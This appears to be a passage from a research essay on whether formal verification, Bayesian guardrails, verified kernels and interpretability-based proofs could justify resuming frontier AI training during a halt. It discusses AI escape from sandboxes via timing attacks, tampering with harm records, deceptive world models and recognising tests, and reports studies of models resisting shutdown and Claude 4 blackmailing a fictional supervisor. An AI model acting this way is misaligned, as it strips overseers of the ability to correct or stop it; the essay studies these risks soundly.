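| Where the argument relies on it | Assumption | How the grid could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Supply and demand shift the frequency by at most 0.1 a second | Two power stations fail at once |
| Correction | The battery delivers whatever the network orders | The battery is nearly empty, and the model doesn't track its charge |
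| Measurement | The reading is the true frequency | A sensor breaks, or an attacker falsifies the reading |
| State | The whole grid has one frequency | A broken line splits the grid in two |
| People | Power companies go on behaving as before | They keep less capacity in reserve because they count on the battery |
| Specification | Only the frequency matters | A controller that can also disconnect customers steadies the frequency by cutting off a hospital |
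| Software | The network in use is the one the verifier checked | Someone has replaced it |

Engineers could add the battery's charge or a second frequency to the model. People's behaviour is harder to include because the system itself can change it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then become more aggressive around them.

Small errors also accumulate. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.6% over an hour and 91.7% over a day, but it is practically worthless over a year. To keep the probability at 99% for a year, the model could be wrong only about once in three billion seconds.

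Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. They would also have a monitor compare events with the model's predictions, and a trustworthy backup controller take over if the two diverge. For example, if the deviation is 0.2 and the network outputs a correction of −0.1, the model predicts a reading between 0 and 0.2, so a reading of 0.3 reveals the error while the frequency is still acceptable. But if the deviation is 0.4 after the correction, the same disturbance pushes it to 0.6, and the monitor detects the error only after the system has broken the specification. A grid may recover from that, but an AI system that has escaped onto the internet may be impossible to recall.

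### A bound for a system that learns its world model

Engineers can write down much of a grid's physics, but a system for more open-ended work would probably have to learn its world model from data, and many theories may fit the same data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. They picture a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. The majority could outvote that member and get the answer wrong, but a committee that acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate can't underestimate the danger.

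Bengio and colleagues weigh theories by plausibility, because almost everything would be blocked if any far-fetched theory were enough to block an action. A theory's prior is its probability before any data, and its posterior is its probability afterwards, which rises if the theory predicted the data better than the other theories did. In the invented case below, a guardrail, which is a program that can block an agent's actions, evaluates one action under four theories.

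| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 1% |
| C | 0.04 | 30% |
| D | 0.01 | 90% |

The average of the estimates, weighted by the posterior, is about 2.4%, so a guardrail that used averages and tolerated 5% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail keeps each theory whose posterior is at least *α* times the combined posterior of that theory and all more plausible ones. With *α* at 0.03, it keeps A, B and C and drops D. The highest estimate among those three is 30%, so it blocks the action.

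Bengio and colleagues prove that if

*α* < *δ* × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true chance of harm, at any time and for any action. The data can be a sequence in which each observation depends on earlier ones. There is a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough of them, it suffices to consult the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm estimate, which is C in the example. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and Bengio and colleagues consider independence unrealistic.

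The true theory must be among the candidates and have a prior above zero. If its prior is one in a thousand and *δ* is 1%, then *α* has to be below 0.00001. The guardrail would then keep theory D as well and estimate the risk at 90%. In a collection of theories rich enough to describe society, the true one would presumably have a much smaller prior, so the guardrail would have to include even less plausible theories.

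Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes and ends the game if a reward is too high. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves. With *α* close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every move, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With *α* close to 1, it rejected few moves and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used averages. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it tolerated a 10% risk per move, since 25 moves at that risk lead to an explosion about 93% of the time. The total risk of a long training run could likewise become high even if every action stayed within its risk limit.

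The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, which a real system could only approximate with a neural network. An agent might learn to exploit the errors in the approximation. It might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the recording equipment works, the data can't distinguish the theory "this causes harm" from the theory "this causes a record of harm". With a small enough *α*, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it could block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

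### What ARIA and LawZero have done

Dalrymple, known as davidad, led ARIA's programme at first, and Ammann now directs it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

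In late 2025 ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools. Ammann explains that it did so because AI was advancing faster than the agency had expected. She adds that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. She wrote this before OpenAI's pauses, which may have changed the prospects for an agreement. ARIA (2025) also cited shorter timelines, and chose cybersecurity partly because results come faster there.

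ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for working software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents, and another is to protect code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann's thesis mostly describes what the toolkit should become. Its best evidence that verified software can withstand attack comes from an earlier American programme. In that programme, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, held up under sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter.

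LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montréal in June 2025, works on AI that learns its world model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio's team, presents a formal safety case for Scientist AI, which estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training rewards the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens in the world after it answers. The predictor also learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

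The paper concludes that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Training doesn't push it towards such dishonesty, and penalises the inaccurate probabilities this would involve. LawZero calls this a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

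### Can anyone model the world and define harm?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification works on systems with complete symbolic rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like them. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

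In an initial reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of these specific points but drew different conclusions. He conceded that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of big obstacles. But he expects that over the next decade, people will face much more powerful adversaries and AI will become much better at mathematics. Better mathematical ability could make proofs easier to find, but it does little to answer the complaint about starting conditions, because someone would still have to measure the grid.

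Dalrymple and colleagues had already accepted part of Dickson's argument. They observe that even a perfect model of physics couldn't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing for the uncertainty. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel as doubting that a safety proof would survive the next revision of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues also address this doubt. They argue that current theories seem completely accurate in certain domains, so a specification can require the system to stay within those domains.

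Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems would be those able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and they reason that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a model accurate enough for an attacker may not be accurate enough for a verifier. The attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, which it can adjust along the way, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan.

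They argue more convincingly that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. In the grid example, a regulator who doubts that *d* stays below 0.1 can check the records of past failures. A reviewer would find it much harder to list the assumptions behind a set of behavioural tests.

Harm is also difficult to specify. A proxy measure that normally tracks harm can stop tracking it once a powerful system starts optimising for that measure. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a controller's choice leaves a district without power, an outcome worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another choice would have kept the lights on, an outcome worth 0.9. The blackout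 counts as harm if the default is 0.9, but not if somebody sets the default at 0.2 because the district often loses power.

Bengio and colleagues propose that the system learn a range of interpretations of "harm" from natural language and stay uncertain among them. This protects against settling on one wrong interpretation, but people can also disagree about what should count as harm, and more data wouldn't resolve that disagreement. If the parties to a treaty disagreed, they would have to negotiate the specification before a verifier could help them.

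Narrower guarantees avoid much of this trouble, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider them useful even if the ambitious proposals fail. The requirement that nobody may log in without valid credentials is fairly easy to state, though requirements for physical devices can be harder. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the biological modelling that one proposal would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The talk favours using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. It predicts that developers who built only such tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

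### What a certificate would permit

A certificate applies to one system, one world model and one specification. The systems that are easiest to certify tend to be those that nobody wants to stop. For example, a regulator could use the grid certificate to approve that controller during a halt, but most halts wouldn't cover such a small network.

Frontier models are valuable largely because they handle tasks that nobody listed in advance, and many of those tasks involve people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This keeps the model of the person simple enough to check. But if a reader might do anything in response to an answer, the verifier has to reject every answer that somebody could put to terrible use. To let useful answers through, the designers have to narrow the set of behaviours,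 and the guarantee then depends on whether they correctly judged what people might do.

A training run may be easier to certify than a model in general use, since the developer controls the surroundings. The world model could describe the computers and their connections, and the specification could require that no data leave that network. A proof that the run meets this specification would support the containment claim in a safety case for training. OpenAI has so far relied on isolation and testing for containment.

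In the earlier hypothetical safety case, the risk was 0.73% when the chance of escape was 5%. Suppose a containment certificate rules out escape if its assumptions hold, and a reviewer is 98% sure that they do. If the chance of escape is still 5% when they fail, the overall chance of escape falls to 0.1% and the risk to about 0.015%. But a highly capable model might find and exploit whatever the certificate's world model left out. If it always escaped when the assumptions failed, the overall chance of escape would be 2% and the risk 0.29%. Either figure is a clear improvement, and might justify resuming training with the model isolated. But neither covers the risk of releasing the finished model or letting staff act on what it writes.

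Each party to a treaty could check a certificate for itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, whose success has depended on each party's ability to verify what the others do. Ammann cautions that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it", and that outsiders need good reason to believe it describes the system in use. The same technology could also help maintain a halt. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only certified programs, and note that control over chips and their supply could limit how fast frontier AI advances. A proof that such a chip enforces a limit on computing power needs no theory of human values or model of society, so it may come well before a proof that would justify lifting the limit.

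### Guarantees that need more capable AI

The ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI may depend on systems that no one could build during a halt. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code well enough for their plan, though they hoped one soon would. They also said that one of their two routes from neural networks to verified code, in which an AI explains its own knowledge, might work only once artificial general intelligence exists. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

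The verifier is the smaller problem. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI on mathematics and computer science alone and letting it interact only with a program that checks proofs. The AI would learn little about the outside world and have no way to act on it. Developers might be able to train such a system below a treaty's cap on computing power, or use existing models, since a halt on training need not ban their use.

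The world model is harder to get during a halt. If building one takes a more capable AI, the decision-makers have to approve at least one frontier run before the guarantee exists. The guarantee might justify later runs, but they would need other grounds for approving the first, such as isolation and tests on smaller models.

LawZero's argument might help justify resuming some training, because it concerns the training process itself. It could support an exception to the halt for a predictor that developers train in isolation using LawZero's method. The predictor's estimates could then serve as a world model for judging other systems. Researchers could test some of the argument's assumptions on small predictors during the halt, but they would still have to show that the results hold for a large one. The argument doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused, which rewards a model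 for the results of its actions.

Anyone who relies on AI to build the world model must also consider whether that AI is trustworthy. Ammann says that how much AI can help her programme depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she treats it as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A deceptive AI could leave a harmful effect out of the world model. The verifier would then issue a certificate that was correct relative to that model, and only someone who audited the model would have a chance of noticing the omission.

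## Do proofs about formal models constrain trained networks?

A certificate for a power grid depends on how well its world model matches the grid. The corrigibility theorems depend on how well a trained network matches the agent that the theorist described. Three gaps can separate a flawless theorem from such a network:

- **Preference gap:** the network may not have the preferences that the theorem assumes. Thornley's results about POST, for example, apply only to agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs.
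- **Generalisation gap:** the network may act as if it had those preferences throughout training, then act differently in new situations.
- **Specification gap:** the theorem may apply to the network but guarantee something other than what people wanted. Nayebi's agent, for instance, has a reason to leave a failing off switch unrepaired.

The generalisation gap is the hardest to detect during training. Thorstad lists misgeneralised goals among the standard worries about AI, citing Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so no test on the original levels could have distinguished the two goals.

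Different kinds of proof close different gaps.

| Kind of proof | Preference gap | Generalisation gap | Specification gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an idealised agent | Open | Open | Narrower, if the theorem exposes unwanted consequences |
| About a finished network's weights | Closed, because the proof concerns outputs and needn't mention preferences | Closed for the inputs that the proof covers | Open |
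| About a training method | Closed if the method's assumptions hold | Closed if they also hold in new situations | Open |

No proof can close the specification gap completely, because someone has to judge whether a formula expresses what people want. But theorems about idealised agents can help people make that judgment. Nayebi's theorem does this by separating corrigibility from benefit.

### The best case: a verified kernel

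The operating-system kernel seL4, which Ammann cites for its resistance to attack, shows how much a proof about a real system can achieve. A kernel manages the computer's memory and controls what each program can access. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification permits. A computer checked the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long.

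The proof concerns the code itself and covers every input the kernel could receive, so it has no counterpart to the preference gap or the generalisation gap. Klein and colleagues explicitly assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Later work made the assumption about the compiler unnecessary for some processors.

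The formal model behind the seL4 proofs doesn't represent how long operations take, so the proofs can't rule out timing attacks. Processors keep recently used data in faster memory, so a program can time its own memory requests and infer what another program has been doing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that use such timing to steal data on common processors. Neither contradicted any theorem about seL4, because the proofs established only that data can't leak through the channels in the model, which is narrower than the guarantee against all leaks that users wanted.

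An AI developer could run a frontier model inside a sandbox built on a verified kernel such as seL4, and the proof would rule out many escapes. A capable model might look for escapes that depend on timing. The AI developer would at least know about that weakness in advance, because seL4's developers state that their proofs do not cover timing.

### Why networks are harder

The seL4 team had a specification to check the code against, and they wrote the code with the proof in mind. A trained network has neither advantage, because nobody can state mathematically everything a language model should do, and the weights come from an automated search.

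The closest thing to a specification is usually a document in ordinary language. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, commits the company's models to accepting human intervention and shutdown, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*. To check a network against that commitment, a verifier would need definitions of "intervention" in terms of the network's numerical inputs and of "accepting" in terms of its numerical outputs. A model that recognises 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token messages, and a great many of those could be shutdown orders.

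Researchers who verify networks therefore choose properties that are easy to state. In an annual competition, each tool receives a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It has a limited time to prove that the condition holds for the whole range or find an input that breaks it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

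That is a high success rate, but on small networks or narrow ranges of input.

| Network | Weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | A sentence stays in the same class when someone rewords it |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | The advice to the pilot is acceptable over set ranges of five measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
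| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when between one and all 150,528 of its input values change |

A network with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of the largest of these networks, which accounted for only 18 of the problems. The vision networks in the table are transformers, like frontier language models, but they were cut down to two or three layers for that test because transformers are difficult to verify. The smaller networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

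The sentence classifiers are closest to how language models are used, since one of them detects when people ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier sorts the lists. The proof covers only the classifier. It holds for every list inside a box drawn around the lists for the rewordings that the researchers generated, so it gives no guarantee for a rewording whose list falls outside the box.

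Size is a problem because the leading tools push a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and the bounds they compute for each neuron's output tend to be too wide. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the two ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1.

Cutting the range into ten pieces narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1. With five inputs, cutting each range into ten gives 100,000 pieces, which a computer can handle. With the 3,072 input values of a small colour image, the number of pieces has 3,073 digits. Good tools avoid most of this work by tracking how neurons depend on one another and splitting only where it helps, but some problems are still hard. One team gave the winning tool 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained to be robust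 to small changes. The tool ran out of time on 5% of all the problems and on 14% of those for one network.

Making a network provably robust can also reduce its performance. One of those classifiers labels 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and the tool could certify only 35% at the larger of two sizes of disturbance. A developer who demanded provable behaviour from a frontier model might have to accept a much weaker one.

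Verification tools make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer from the competition's winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from a newcomer with a late bug. They hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check, as the seL4 team did. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. The mismatch is small, but the organisers had to write special rules for cases in which rounding changes the verdict.

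These proofs constrain real trained networks, which a theorem about an idealised agent cannot do alone. They could support narrow claims in a safety case, such as the reliability of a small filter that monitors a larger model. They are far from proving that a frontier model complies with shutdown orders, and even tools thousands of times faster would not be enough, because there is no specification of compliance to prove.

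### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A verifier might do better with an explanation of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's weights and internal activity to explain the algorithms it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to write shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

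Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned a simple method. They pay more attention to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as the whole number just below it, and then copy the number they attended to most.

Each network has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can establish its exact accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues compared this brute-force proof with others that rely on the explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

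| Proof | Computing operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three internal pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further checks | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged. Their guarantees are weaker because the explanation of the networks isn't perfectly faithful, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

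Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to larger proofs is that the parts of a network nobody can explain look like noise, and the worst-case effect of noise grows quickly as it passes through more parts. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each move the right answer's score up or down by 1, and the right answer leads by 20. If the directions are random and independent, the total movement is typically about 10, and the right answer loses its lead only about 2% of the time. But a proof has to allow for all 100 parts lowering the score, so it can't guarantee the right answer. A frontier model has far more parts, and researchers can explain few of them.

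The pessimism has an advantage, though, because a mistaken explanation in a compact proof leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, and cites two later papers that also use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that an explanation can be intuitive and fit a network's behaviour without matching its computations. If a developer claims to understand why a model obeys shutdown orders, a reviewer could test the claim by asking how strong a bound that understanding supports.

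Compact proofs can close the generalisation gap only for inputs that someone has described mathematically, such as four numbers from 0 to 63. They can't cover whatever users may type next year, because no one has described that mathematically. Compact proofs also can't close the specification gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* observes that interpretability helps people verify and control behaviour but doesn't determine which behaviour to ask for.

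### ARC's estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, hopes to cover larger networks by accepting something weaker than a proof. Its researchers look for a heuristic explanation, which predicts a network's behaviour from its weights but can be wrong. In the example with 100 unexplained parts, they would assume that the parts push in random directions unless they found a reason to think otherwise. They would then estimate a failure rate of about 2%, whereas a proof could guarantee nothing.

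The presumption is risky if the parts are in fact correlated. ARC's answer is that striking patterns have reasons, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a November 2026 New York Times report. If a coin lands on the same side 1,000 times in a row, there is almost certainly a cause, and ARC bets that the same principle holds inside AI systems.

In 2025 Neyman and colleagues at ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3*n* bits. It concerns the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so the circuit should have about 2ⁿ exceptions, or about a million when *n* is 20. A circuit with no exceptions would be an extreme coincidence unless its structure explained it.

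The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with the property when given a reasonably short hint for that circuit, while for at least 99% of random circuits no hint makes it accept. Because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits, its acceptance is weaker than a proof. If the conjecture is true, remarkable behaviour of this kind always has an explanation that people could check, but finding it might still be very hard.

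ARC's main result of 2026 is more practical. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer.

For example, suppose a single neuron receives two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and multiplies one by 3 and the other by 4. The sum of the two products follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Someone who estimated this average from 10,000 random trials would typically be off by about 0.03.

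The outputs of this neuron no longer follow a bell curve, so the next layer is harder to analyze. Wu and colleagues track a limited set of numbers called cumulants. The first two are the mean and the variance, and the rest measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. They update these numbers layer by layer through to the output. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but the calculation slower.

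They prove that for networks of a fixed depth, once the width and the required accuracy are high enough, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers neurons with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with a more common kind of neuron, four hidden layers and about 330,000 weights, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

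The method helps most with rare events, which matter most for safety. In the example, the chance that the neuron's sum exceeds 25 is about one in 3.5 million. The bell curve formula gives this figure immediately, but 10,000 trials would almost certainly include no such case. A developer with such a method for frontier models could estimate the chance of a catastrophic action that is too rare to show up in tests. Wu and colleagues also suggest training networks on these estimates to make such actions even rarer.

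So far, though, the theorem and the main experiments concern untrained networks with random weights, which can't have learned to resist shutdown. Training creates the kind of hidden structure that a presumption of randomness could miss. As a first step toward trained networks, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, random one. Their method also becomes less accurate in deeper networks, and it requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games and simulated physics but not for a language model's conversations.

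Antena 3 reports that ARC has eight employees. One of them, the physicist Mike Winer, estimates a 1% chance that its work helps prevent a catastrophe. He considers the work worth pursuing because he puts the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%. These are one researcher's estimates, but they suggest that a decision-maker shouldn't plan a restart around ARC's success.

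### What language models do when told to stop

No proof covers how a frontier model responds to shutdown, but researchers can measure it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI behaviour, began reporting such measurements in 2025. Thorstad describes the fuller study, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown during a task 88% to 95% of the time.

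An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task left the rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that the models had been confused about what people wanted. They tested three leading models and found that resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If the resistance had come from a preference for survival, it should have grown stronger when the models learned this.

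The rebuttal is persuasive about the motive in those tests but less reassuring about shutdown as a safeguard. An emergency order may be hasty or ambiguous, and a model that resists because it is confused still keeps running. Thorstad accepts that shutdown requests need to be clear and well explained, especially when a catastrophe could result. He denies that the results show much about catastrophes, because the study used a single kind of task in which resistance did no significant harm. He also reads most of the results for models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading fits the runs with explicit instructions better than the runs without them, where o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time.

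The most important finding for anyone applying a theorem is how much the wording mattered. Thornley's agents rank outcomes, and a theorist can deduce their choices from the ranking. A few extra words changed Grok 4's rate from 67% to 2%, although the outcomes were the same. One could still describe the model as having preferences, including one for following instructions, but they would be hard to infer from a few tests. Behaviour also varies between situations. Thorstad recounts another experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to prevent its own shutdown.

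Low measured rates also leave some risk. A model that resists 2% of the time would, on average, ignore 20 of every 1,000 orders.

### Applying a theorem approximately

Physicists use theorems about frictionless surfaces although no such surface exists, because they can measure friction and correct for it. A theorem about agents could be useful in the same way if its conclusion still held when its assumptions were slightly wrong, and if testers could measure how wrong they were.

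The earlier comparison between an ordinary agent and one with Neutrality+ shows how this might work. The first cares about how long it runs, and the second ignores the effect of its actions on that. Suppose a trained network is a mixture, and gives a weight of *λ* to the ordinary agent's values and 1 − *λ* to those of the neutral agent. If it leaves the button alone, both sets of values give 7. If it blocks the button, and blocking lowers its utility by *c* at either run length, the neutral value is 7 − *c* and the ordinary value is 9.4 − *c*. The mixture therefore gives

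7 − *c* + 2.4*λ*,

and the network blocks the button only if *c* is less than 2.4*λ*.

A network that is 10% ordinary would give up as much as 0.24 units of utility to stay on, and one that is 1% ordinary would give up 0.024. So it is enough for the network to satisfy the theorem's assumption approximately, as long as the developer makes sure that every available way of blocking the button reduces the network's utility by more than it would give up to stay on, for instance by making tampering slow and laborious. This becomes easier as *λ* shrinks.

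Testers can also use the formula to decide what to measure. They can offer a model ways to avoid shutdown that set back its task less and less, and record the size of the setback when it first accepts. Without the theory, they might only have counted how often it resisted at one arbitrary level of setback. The same theory gives trainers a target. Thornley and Roman, for example, rewarded simple agents for choosing at random between short and long runs.

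Measuring the departure is the weak point. Tests on a sample of situations show how a model usually behaves, but a guarantee needs a limit on its worst departure, as Nayebi's error bound does. The example also assumes that *λ* is the same everywhere, but Grok 4's response to a change of wording suggests that no single number would describe a real model. Testers could look for the situations in which *λ* is highest and use that figure, but there might be a higher value that they hadn't found.

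In a limited restart, a developer could repeat these measurements during training and halt the run if the model starts giving up more to avoid shutdown. This would not help if the model had learned to recognise the tests and accept shutdown only during them.

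## Could an impossibility theorem rule out resuming?

Some researchers argue that nobody will ever be able to guarantee the safety of a sufficiently capable AI system, even one that cannot recognise tests. If they could prove this, the parties to a halt might stop looking for conditions under which to resume training. The best-known attempt at a proof builds on Turing's 1936 theorem about the halting problem, which Nayebi also used to show that no program can check every agent for corrigibility.

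### From the halting problem to harm

Turing's theorem has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a tester could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. One could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would halt if it read its own text. Contrary runs forever if that program would halt, and halts if it wouldn't. So when Contrary reads its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so no such tester can exist.

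In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. This applies to "never produces a harmful output", even if harm is defined exactly. It doesn't apply to properties of how a program is written, such as its length, which can be checked by counting characters.

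Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which decides whether a program *R* will harm people when its input is *D*, the state of the world. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which follows the same plan as the agent in Nayebi's proof. It runs a computation *T* on an input *I*, cut off from the outside world, and harms people once *T* has halted. Therefore

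Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

So, as in Nayebi's proof, there can't be a perfect checker. For example, let *T* go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and nobody has proved or disproved it. With this *T*, HaltHarm is harmful if and only if Goldbach was wrong, so a perfect checker would have to settle his conjecture.

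Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs the harm checker, which they argue cannot exist, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. To connect this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and has at least one operation that harms people.

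### A checker for everything, or a proof about one program

The title of the Max Planck Society's press release for the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, claims much more than the theorem supports. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to such readings in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), which points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, have proofs.

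Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before halting. At the time of their paper, the record for a program with five internal states was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. So people have classified all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state programs, although no general method exists for deciding whether a program halts. They may not be able to do the same for six states, because whether one six-state program halts depends on an unsolved problem in number theory.

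Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that designers could restrict themselves to programs that are easier to check. They answer that a superintelligent machine would need powerful sensors and an unrestricted programming language to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER responds that even an AI that surpassed people at every routine human task wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out, and nobody calls people unpredictable in principle.

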